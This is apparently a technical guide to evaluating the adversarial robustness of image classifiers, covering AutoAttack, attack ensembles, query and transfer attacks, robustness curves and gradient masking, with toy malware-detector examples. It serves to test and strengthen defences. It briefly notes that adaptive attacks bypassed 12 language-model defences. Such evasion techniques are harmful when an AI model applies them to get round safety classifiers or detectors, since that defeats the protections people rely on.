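APGD, or Auto-PGD, is PGD with a step size that adjusts automatically, so that it explores widely at first and refines its result later. It begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the permitted range in one move. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far. It does the same if the best loss has stopped improving and the last check left the step size unchanged. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six versions of ordinary PGD on 32 of the 43 models.

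The second part of AutoAttack uses APGD with a different loss, because a model's owner can accidentally make the gradient of cross-entropy zero. Suppose someone multiplies both weights in the malware detector by 200. The malicious program's score rises from 0.7 to 140. The detector's answers stay the same, because multiplying by 200 never changes a score's sign, and an attacker still needs a budget of just over 0.233. But the probability of "harmless" is now about 10⁻⁶¹, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero too, so neither FGSM nor PGD moves the input. The script reports that the detector is robust at ε = 0.25, and it would report the same for any other budget.

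Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model. Nearly all the entries in its gradient were zero, so PGD did almost nothing. Dividing the model's logits by a constant, which leaves its answers unchanged, was enough to make the attack work much better. Their more general remedy is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, max_{i≠y} z_i is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest logits overall. The loss is negative while the model is right and positive once it is wrong. With logits of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5. Because the scale cancels out, the attack behaves the same way however confident the model's scores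 look.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which steers the attack toward one chosen wrong class, t:

Targeted DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

The new denominator keeps the loss from becoming constant. With the old one, if the correct class had the highest score and t the third-highest, the denominator would equal the numerator, so the loss would stay at −1 and its gradient would be zero. AutoAttack runs the attack once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, and any wrong answer counts as a success. On a few models, the targeted attack lowered robust accuracy much further than the untargeted one. One model's robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack with five restarts and 35.93% under the targeted attack.

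The basic DLR loss requires at least three classes and the targeted version at least four, so a detector with only two classes, "malicious" and "harmless", needs a different loss. The difference between the two logits is an obvious choice, and its gradient doesn't vanish just because the logits are large.

FAB is a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error instead of the highest loss within a budget. At each step it treats the boundary between two classes as flat and computes the distance to it, much like the hand calculation that gave 0.7/3. The script then checks whether the change is within ε. An untargeted version would consider the boundary with every other class at each step, which takes too much computation for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so AutoAttack limits the attack to nine target classes.

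Square Attack tries random changes within the budget and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error. This is usually less efficient than following a gradient, but because Square Attack doesn't use gradients, it can still work when they are zero or misleading.

### Scoring several attacks together

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image toward robust accuracy only if the model labels it correctly under all of them. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, attack A makes it mislabel 300 of those, and attack B makes it mislabel 250, including 200 that A also affects. Together the attacks cause errors on 350 images, which leaves 550 correct, so robust accuracy against the two attacks is 55%.

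Attack A alone would give 60% and attack B alone 65%. Reporting the lower figure would be wrong because it ignores the 50 images that B broke and A did not. The right answer can't be calculated from the summary figures for A and B, because the number of images both attacks broke could have been anything from 0 to 250. A script must therefore save the result of every attack on every image.

Liu, Peng and Tang (2023), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, write the rule as a maximum. For each image, an attack scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The ensemble's score on that image is the highest score of any member, and its success rate is the average over all images. Adding an attack cannot lower this rate. Researchers also apply the rule to attacks they choose themselves. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification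 and Attenuation* (2026) gives a worst-case score over the clean image, FGSM, two lengths of PGD and another gradient attack, and reports AutoAttack's result alongside it.

Each attack in such an ensemble should start from the original image, or at least measure its budget from that image. If attack B starts from attack A's output and treats it as the original, the two changes can add up to 2ε. In the malware example, two attacks with budgets of 0.2 could then flip an answer that no single change within 0.2 can flip.

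To save time, a script can run B only on the images that survive A. The final figure is still 55%, but B will look weaker than it is, because the log will show that it broke 50 of 600 images when on its own it would have broken 250 of 900. A tester who wants to compare attacks has to run each one on every image.

### What AutoAttack found in 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had claimed. Among the 49 models that always give the same answer to the same input, AutoAttack's figure was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for 8. One handwritten-digit classifier's robust accuracy fell from a claimed 64.25% to zero. In the exception, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the model's developers had obtained with 180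 restarts of a 200-step attack.

Some papers had tested only part of the test set, so a few of the smaller differences may be noise, but the large ones are not. Croce and Hein remark that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines by Carlini and colleagues could end up with a poor evaluation, so the developers hadn't necessarily been careless.

The next table gives the robust accuracy of five of the CIFAR-10 models under each attack, at a budget of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

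| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled data | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
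| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

APGD with cross-entropy barely lowered the accuracy of the neural level sets model, which has vanishing gradients. FAB did not fool the k-winners-take-all model on any image, while Square was by far the best of the four attacks on that model. Square alone would have given the Jacobian model a robust accuracy of 71.43%, even though that model has almost no robustness. APGD with the DLR loss was the most dependable of the four. Across all 49 models, it was always less than 12 points behind the best single attack, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some model.

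The amount of computation AutoAttack needs depends on the model, because it stops attacking an image once one of its attacks succeeds. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, counted forward and backward passes for 13 models under ℓ∞ budgets. The count ranged from 192 passes per image, for a model with no robust accuracy, to 6,691, for one with 67.8%.

People trim the test to reduce computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, cut the iterations from 100 to 40, and used a quarter of the test images. The paper acknowledges that the attack will miss some borderline images as a result. Trimming is sensible when comparing drafts of a model, but the final figure should come from the full package, and trimmed results should not be compared with full ones.

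Other researchers have since built ensembles that compete with AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues wrote a program that repeatedly adds whichever attack breaks the most new images per iteration. Its ensembles did at least as well as existing ones on 44 of 45 leading defences, and on 29 they measured the lowest robust accuracy yet. Scionis and colleagues built ensembles of newer minimum-norm attacks, with a limit of 12,000 passes. At AutoAttack's usual budgets, these lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did for ℓ2, but by 0.2 points less for ℓ∞. In the most common kind of test, then, it is still hard to beat AutoAttack by much with another fixed package. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes it as the standard tool.

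### Where the leaderboard stands

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on published models and offers many of them for download. In April 2026 its main list, for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, held 98 defended models and one ordinary classifier for comparison. The table below gives the highest robust accuracy on three of its lists. CIFAR-100 is a similar set of small photographs with 100 classes. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares the leaderboard's models with ordinary classifiers.

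| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Highest robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% (AutoAttack only) | 78.80% |

The CIFAR-10 record has risen a long way from the 2017 model's 44.04%, but the best classifier on the list still fails on more than a quarter of test images when each pixel value can change by at most 8 on a 255-step scale. Progress may have slowed or moved elsewhere, since Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024. The top entry is the best of the submitted models, and better unsubmitted ones may exist.

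Defending a model also lowers its accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared each defended model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design. On average the defended models were 7.59 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 17.47 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. About half the comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one, so these averages are approximate. A buyer should still ask for the undefended version's accuracy, because the robust model's clean accuracy alone doesn't show how much the defence lowered it.

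RobustBench ranks models by their best known robust accuracy, the lowest accuracy that any credible attack has produced. It does this because, according to its statement of purpose, developers might tune new defences to withstand AutoAttack in particular. The organisers therefore welcome results from adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

Under this policy, the model with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 list ranks second. The model, MeanSparse, scored 75.28%, but an attack adapted to its defence lowered that to 73.10%. A CIFAR-100 model with the same defence fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, according to RobustBench. The ImageNet leader in the table also uses this defence, and its 62.12% comes from AutoAttack alone, so that figure is probably too high.

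Sometimes restarting an attack many times is enough. The k-winners-take-all model had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, and one restart of APGD with 30 restarts of Square reduced this to 7.40%.

### Attacking through queries

Every part of AutoAttack except Square needs gradients, so the tester must have the model's weights. An outsider who can only send inputs has to get the same information through queries.

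If the model returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one input slightly at a time. In the malware example, the score at (0.6, 0.5) is 0.7. Raising x₁ by 0.01 gives 0.72, and raising x₂ by 0.01 gives 0.69. Dividing each change in score by 0.01 gives 2 and −1, which are the weights. This took three queries. A CIFAR-10 image would need 3,073 queries for a single gradient, and 100 steps of PGD would need 307,300. Square Attack's random search uses 5,000.

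Nudging also fails on models whose scores change in jumps. A decision tree gives the same score to all inputs that end up in the same branch, so a small nudge usually leaves the score unchanged and the estimated gradient is zero. This probably explains why ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from scores, failed on every network record when Silva and colleagues tested it on a classifier made of decision trees.

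Many systems return only a decision. BoundaryAttack and HopSkipJump, which Silva and colleagues also ran, work on such systems by starting with an input that the model already gets wrong and moving it toward the original. In the malware example, the attacker might start at (0, 1), which the detector calls harmless, and search along the straight line to (0.6, 0.5). Each query halves the part of the line left to search, so seven queries locate the boundary to within 1% of the line's length. The crossing point is about (0.353, 0.706), where the larger of the two changes is 0.247. That is close to the true minimum of 0.233 but exceeds a budget of 0.24, so the attacker has to make more queries along the boundary to find a closer point. This takes far longer with 3,072 inputs instead of two.

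Query attacks usually find fewer errors than gradient attacks. The model trained with extra unlabelled data had a robust accuracy of 66.63% under Square and 59.53% under the full package. The higher figure is a fair estimate for an outsider who has 5,000 queries, sees the scores and uses Square, but it would be wrong to present it as the model's general robustness.

### Borrowing adversarial examples from another model

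The false buyer who attacks a substitute model and posts the resulting reviews is carrying out a transfer attack, which needs almost no queries.

Such an attack works better the more closely the substitute's gradient matches the direction of the real target's. Suppose the attacker's substitute for the malware detector computes 1.5x₁ − 1.2x₂. The weights are wrong but their signs are right, so FGSM on the substitute produces (0.35, 0.75) at ε = 0.25, which fools the real detector. If the substitute computes 2x₁ + 0.5x₂, FGSM lowers both inputs and produces (0.35, 0.25). The real detector's score there is 0.45, and the attack fails. In a large linear model with weights of equal size, a substitute that gets 80% of the signs right gives 60% of the full effect, because the wrong 20% cancel an equal number of right ones.

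A failed transfer attack is therefore hard to interpret, because the target may be robust or the substitute may be a poor match. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by using several substitutes, including one with the same design and training data as the target. The per-image scoring rule still applies, but if the script counts an image as broken when a version made with any of ten substitutes fools the target, the result describes an attacker who can submit ten versions of each input.

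Transfer attacks are also worth trying when the tester has the model's weights. One model on RobustBench adds a component based on differential equations to an existing robust classifier. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%, compared with 66.58% for the original classifier. But adversarial inputs made by running APGD on the original classifier reduced the new model's robust accuracy to 64.20%, so the added component had in fact made the classifier slightly less robust. The transferred inputs were evidently more effective because the new model's own gradients were a poor guide for finding adversarial inputs, a problem called gradient masking.

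The main options for a CIFAR-10 image compare as follows.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | weights | 2 passes |
| PGD, 100 steps, 10 restarts | weights | 2,000 passes |
| AutoAttack | weights | 192 to 6,691 passes in the tests by Scionis and colleagues |
| Square Attack | scores | up to 5,000 queries |
| PGD with estimated gradients, 100 steps | scores | 307,300 queries |
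| Transfer | a substitute model | 1 query per version sent, plus the cost of the substitute |

A pass on the tester's own hardware takes a fraction of a second. A query to someone else's service may cost money, run into a rate limit or alert the owner, so 5,000 queries can be a bigger burden than 6,691 passes. For Square Attack, the script should record how many queries the attack needs to first succeed on each image. A single run of up to 5,000 queries then also gives the success rate at lower limits, such as 20, 100 or 1,000, and the tester can look up the rate for the real service's limit.

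## Measuring robustness across perturbation sizes

Most published robust accuracies, including those on RobustBench, are measured at a single perturbation budget, and the choice of budget can change which of two models looks better. Suppose a tester knows the smallest perturbation that fools each of two models on each of the same five images, measured as an ℓ∞ norm in units of 1/255.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
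|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Model B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

A model is robust on an image at a given budget if the smallest change that makes it misclassify the image is larger than that budget. At ε = 4/255, model B classifies all five images correctly and model A only three. At 8/255, A still classifies three correctly, but B only one. Someone selling either model could choose a budget that favours it and still report accurate numbers.

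Real models change places too. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained with four robust training methods. These are the robust accuracies at three budgets:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
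| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and last at 8/255. Testing at one or two more budgets doesn't fully solve the problem of rankings that change with the budget. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two sets of budgets with none in common, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second. They also checked 22 robustness papers from conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 reported results at only one budget.

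### The robustness curve

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget:

ρ(ε) = (1/n) Σ_i I[d(x_i) > ε]

Here n is the number of test inputs, and d(x_i) is the size of the smallest change that makes the model wrong on input x_i. I is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An input that the model already gets wrong has a d of zero, so the curve starts at clean accuracy. It never rises as ε grows. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed this plot to study robustness as a whole instead of at isolated budgets.

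Model A's curve drops to 60% by 3/255 and stays there until 9/255. Model B's curve stays at 100% until 5/255, then falls to zero by 9/255. The curves meet at 6/255, where both models classify three images correctly.

A curve can also show that a model does well up to the tested budget and badly just beyond it. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two models, one for handwritten digits and one for pictures of clothing, changed slope at roughly the budget used in training. They suggest that this could be a sign of overfitting, in which training pushed the smallest changes that fool the models only just past that budget.

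Measuring accuracy at large perturbation sizes helps check whether the attack works. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any image into the same solid grey picture, so no model can do better than guessing. If the measured accuracy at that budget is still high, the attack has failed.

### Getting the whole curve from one run

PGD and most of AutoAttack work at a fixed budget, so plotting robustness against ε requires a separate run at each value. A minimum-norm attack, such as FAB, needs only one run because it looks for the smallest successful change to each input. The script can save the sizes of these changes, sort them, and count how many exceed any given ε.

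Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, describe one such attack, FMN. It works much like PGD, except that it adjusts the budget at every step:

- If the attack has not yet fooled the model, it estimates how far away the nearest error is and sets ε to that distance.
- If the current input fools the model, the attack saves it if the change is the smallest so far, then reduces ε by a small fraction.
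- If the current input doesn't fool the model but an earlier one did, the attack raises ε by a small fraction.

After each adjustment to ε, the attack takes a gradient step and projects the result back within the new ε. The fractional adjustments shrink during the run, so the search crosses back and forth over the boundary between right and wrong answers in smaller and smaller steps.

The estimate in the first case is

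ε = ‖δ‖_p + L / ‖∇L‖_q

where δ is the current change, and L is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the others. For an ℓ∞ attack, ‖∇L‖_q is the sum of the gradient's entries, ignoring their signs. The malware detector's score of 0.7 and weights of 2 and −1 give an estimate of 0.7/3, which matches the hand calculation because the detector is linear. In a neural network the first estimate may be far off, and the later steps have to correct it.

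A script can also search for the smallest successful change by running a fixed-budget attack at different budgets. Suppose the smallest successful change to an image is 5/255. The script tries 1/255 and doubles the budget after each failure, so 1, 2 and 4 fail and 8 succeeds. It then tries 6, halfway between 4 and 8, and keeps halving the gap. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used this binary search to draw robustness curves for 16 models. The ranking of two well-known adversarially trained models, PGD-AT and TRADES, reversed between budgets of 0.05 and 0.15, although 0.15 is nearly five times the usual 8/255.

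Whichever method the tester uses, the measured curve is an upper bound on the true one, because an attack may miss the smallest change.

### Testing the attacks themselves

How far the measured curve lies above the true one depends on the attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, taken from six libraries and from the original authors' code. Each was run on up to nine image classifiers, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

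AttackBench enforces the limit without editing the attack's code, by wrapping the model in a layer that counts passes. After the last permitted pass, the layer returns only correct answers and zero gradients, so the attack can keep running but gets no further information. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found during the run, because some implementations return only the last example they tried.

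For each image, the benchmark then takes the smallest change that any attack found. Here is an invented case with two attacks on model A:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Attack 2 | 6 | 3 | 11 | 10 | 14 |
| Best in the pool | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

The best results give a curve of their own, which serves as the standard for each attack. The comparison uses the area under the curve:

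Area = ∫ ρ(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_min

where ε_min is the budget at which the pool's best curve reaches zero, in this case 11/255. The area is simply the average of the changes in the table, with any change above ε_min counted as ε_min. For the pool's best it is (2 + 3 + 9 + 10 + 11)/5 = 7. For attack 1 it is 7.6, and for attack 2 it is 8.2. A stronger attack has a smaller area.

The score, which Cinà and colleagues call local optimality and Scionis and colleagues call the Attack Optimality Index (AOI), is

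AOI = (ρ(0)·ε_min − Area of the attack) / (ρ(0)·ε_min − Area of the pool's best)

The product ρ(0)·ε_min is the area for an attack that never succeeds, here 1 × 11 = 11. Attack 1 scores (11 − 7.6)/(11 − 7) = 85%, and attack 2 scores 70%. An attack that always fails scores 0%, and one that matches the pool's best on every image scores 100%. An attack's global score is the average of its scores over several models.

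No attack in the benchmark reached a global score of 100%. Two versions of APGD scored highest under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, at 97.6% and 97.5%. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

The same attack could perform very differently from one library to another. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in ART scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the number of random starts. ART's version made five at each budget, where the original made one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. The 2,000-pass limit therefore explains part of the difference, and five starts should help in a test at one budget with no limit. But a tester who ran ART's default settings under a similar limit would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

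The original code can perform worse than a reimplementation. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, the original scored 39.1% and the version in Adversarial Library scored 97%. The original used the cross-entropy loss and the library used DLR, which may explain the gap.

Some of the code crashed. The ℓ0 version of FMN in Foolbox, for example, stopped with an error during its projection step. Testers will notice a crash, but they may miss a poor default because it still produces a plausible number. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, advise practitioners to audit an implementation before relying on it. One low-effort way is to run two implementations on the same hundred images and compare the changes they find for each image.

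### Ensembles for the whole curve

The ensembles that Scionis and colleagues compared with AutoAttack at its usual budgets were designed for the whole curve. Their program started with a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks, some with random restarts and some aimed at particular wrong classes, and repeatedly added the queries that raised the average AOI most relative to their number. (A query is one forward or backward pass.) It stopped at totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so a tester can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same run later.

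The study used 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per model. The program used 17 of the models to choose its ensembles, leaving 13 to test them on. AOI on those 13 was within 0.4 percentage points of AOI on the first 17, so the ensembles hadn't just adapted to the models used to choose them.

These are the results on the 13 held-out models at 12,000 queries. The last two columns count the models on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack.

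| Norm | Average AOI, AutoAttack | Average AOI, ensemble | Over the whole curve | At the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The ensemble is clearly better under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was already close to the pool's best, with scores between 98.3% and 99.7%, which left little room for improvement. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack was still the better choice on most models, because an attack can have a smaller area overall and still find fewer errors at the budget a tester cares about.

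AutoAttack's curve is also an approximation. Because AutoAttack doesn't return the smallest change that fools a model, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets for each model and joined the results with straight lines. This interpolation could raise or lower its score slightly, and under ℓ∞ the two averages differ by only about a third of a point. A practical advantage of the ensemble is that the computation needed for the entire curve is fixed in advance.

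### How close the pool comes to the true minimum

An AOI of 99.6% means an attack nearly matched the best results in its pool. If every attack in the pool misses the same weakness, they can all score well even though the model's true robustness curve is much lower.

Researchers can measure that gap on small networks. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, ran seven methods, including PGD and plain random noise, on about 2,200 images each from a dataset of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They then used an exact solver to find the provably smallest change that works for each image. The best changes found by the seven methods were too large by an average of 4.09% for the digits and 2.21% for CIFAR-10, where the error was less than 1/255 for 98.4% of images.

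That is a good result for a fairly ordinary pool, but even a small error can change the result for an image near the budget. If the true minimum for an image is 7.9/255 and the pool's best is 2.21% too large, the script records 8.07/255 and counts the image as robust at 8/255. The networks had only about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, because the solver is too slow for large ones. The averages also leave out the 12% to 16% of images for which the solver didn't find a precise enough answer. Marro and Lombardi caution that the results may not carry over to other models.

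A pool of similar attacks is more likely to miss the same weaknesses. Both AttackBench and the study by Scionis and colleagues used only attacks that follow gradients, so neither would reliably measure the robustness of a model like k-winners-take-all, on which Square Attack did best. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that black-box attacks could be added to the pool. The conference version of the benchmark paper, *AttackBench* (2025), recommends testing new defences against attacks other than the ones researchers normally use.

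### Ranking models without choosing a budget

Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank their models at ten different budgets. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places as the budget changed. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved at least two places. But under ℓ∞ they found only one pair of models whose order first changed beyond the usual budget. This suggests that much of the reshuffling happened at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy still strongly influences the ranking.

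They propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI) to rank models without choosing a perturbation budget. For each image, they find the smallest change that fools each model and keep the largest of these. The results form the curve of an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. A model's DOI is the area under its curve divided by the area under this ideal curve.

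For models A and B, the largest values on the five images are 5, 6, 9, 10 and 11, which average 8.2. Model A has an area of 7 and a DOI of 85%, and model B has an area of 6.8 and a DOI of 83%. Their DOIs are almost equal, although B is much better at 4/255 and A is much better at 8/255. If the threat model sets the attacker's budget at 4/255, B is the better choice despite its lower DOI. The index is more useful when the relevant budget is unknown. Adding a model to the comparison can change the DOI of the models already in it.

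A tester who uses DOI still has to choose a norm. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under ℓ∞ was 14th of 20 under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. A buyer who saw only the ℓ∞ ranking could easily mistake that model for the most robust overall.

Curves can also save computing time when a team compares a new model with an established one. Scionis and colleagues suggest first attacking the new model with 4,000 queries per image. If its curve is below the established model's 12,000-query curve at every perturbation size, the team can reject it after a third of the queries, because more queries can only lower the curve further. In one of their examples, the new model failed this way. However, the established model's curve is also only an upper bound on its robustness, so a stronger attack on that model could still reverse the order.

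## When a model only appears robust

If a model keeps most of its accuracy under attack, either the model is robust or the attack didn't work, and the accuracy figure alone can't distinguish the two. Attacks often fail because of gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients useless to an attack even though adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation budget. Some developers have caused gradient masking on purpose, and many have done so by accident.

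### How an attack goes wrong

Suppose the developer of the malware detector rounds both inputs to the nearest 0.05 before computing the score 2x₁ − x₂. The rounding doesn't stop the attack, because the malicious program at (0.6, 0.5) still scores 0.7, and the altered version at (0.35, 0.75) still scores −0.05 and passes as harmless. But a tiny change to an input almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. The script therefore reports that the detector is robust at ε = 0.25.

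Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this a shattered gradient. They get around it with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real detector, including the rounding, to get each score, but when it computes the gradient, it treats the rounding as a step that returns its input unchanged. This approximation is close because rounding moves an input by at most 0.025. The score's gradient is again (2, −1), and PGD succeeds as it did without the rounding. The same method works on JPEG compression and other steps that have no useful gradient, if the tester can find a smooth function that behaves similarly.

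Some defences randomly crop, mask or add noise to each input, so the gradient from one run may point the wrong way for the next. An attack can average the gradient over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Averaging over 40 independent runs reduces the noise to about a sixth of that in a single gradient.

Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence runs an input through a long series of computations, such as a loop that repeatedly cleans an image. Athalye and colleagues avoid this by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, so the attack can skip the loop when it computes the gradient.

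An attack can fail even when the gradients are good. It may take too few steps, discard an adversarial example it found along the way, or optimize an objective that doesn't match the attacker's goal.

### Two rounds of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, reducing accuracy to 0% in four cases. The other two defences used adversarial training, and one of them was the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model from 2017.

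Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one without needing new techniques. The defences' developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

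One of the thirteen defences was tested with a subtly flawed attack. The defence adds a detector for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A classifier first names a class, and that class's detector then accepts or rejects the image. The developers' adaptive attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes. But the attacker only has to fool the detector for the class the classifier named, so the attack could end up raising the score of a detector that didn't affect the result.

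Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time, pushed the classifier toward it, and then raised the score of that class's detector. Trying all nine wrong classes reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images. They had expected this defence to survive because its developers "seemed to have done everything right". Giving the original attack more steps would not have corrected its goal.

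Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed 12 defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the same persistent cycle for classifiers, in which defences are proposed and then broken. According to the paper, adversarial training has held up under adaptive attack, but often fails against kinds of attack not used in training.

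### Checking the attack

Athalye and colleagues list several signs of masked gradients, and a script can test for most of them with attacks it already includes. It makes sense to start with the checks that need the least compute.

The tester should rerun the attack with more iterations and restarts. If accuracy drops, the original attack stopped too early, and the tester should keep increasing both settings until accuracy levels off. Comparing PGD with FGSM also helps, because PGD takes many steps and should beat FGSM, which takes only one. If FGSM does better, PGD is probably stuck in a local optimum, or its code has a bug.

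**A very large ε.** Accuracy should fall to zero at an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 1, which lets the attacker replace the whole image. If it doesn't, the tester should first check for mistakes such as a step size too small to use the larger budget or code that still clips to the old budget. If the code is correct, the gradients or the loss aren't giving the attack a useful direction. Accuracy should also fall steadily as ε grows. A model that is as accurate at 32/255 as at 8/255 is probably making the attack fail without being robust.

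**Black-box attacks.** A black-box attack should not find more errors than a white-box attack, which has more information. If Square Attack or a transfer attack finds more errors than PGD, the model's gradients are misleading. If 100,000 random points within the allowed perturbation include an adversarial example that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack needs fixing.

**Averaging over randomness.** The script should send the same unaltered image through the model several times. If the scores change, the model is random, and the attack should average its gradients over more and more runs until accuracy stops falling. ME-Net, one of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, hides random pixels and reconstructs the image. With one random mask per gradient, PGD reduced ME-Net's accuracy to 35%, close to the figure its developers had reported. Averaging over 40 masks reduced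 it to 15%.

A second version of ME-Net, which also used adversarial training, fell from 50% to 32% accuracy. The same network with adversarial training alone kept more than 40%, so adding ME-Net made it weaker. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used in training was too weak to produce the most useful training examples.

A randomized model is also harder to score because it may label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, even without an attack. If a script tries each altered image 50 times and counts the attack as successful after any error, it should test the clean images the same way. Otherwise, the attack's success rate will include errors that the model would have made anyway.

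Passing every check doesn't prove that a model is robust. Athalye and colleagues warned that their signs of gradient masking might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat them as a sufficient test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues studied defences that add random noise inside a network and concluded that the signs can't show whether masking explains these defences' apparent robustness.

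### Indicators of Attack Failure

These checks compare the results of whole attacks. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) proposes six tests of what happens inside an attack as it runs.

| Indicator | When the script raises it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | the loss varies a lot among points very close to the input | average the gradients |
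| Silent success | the last input fails, but an earlier one fooled the model | save the best input |
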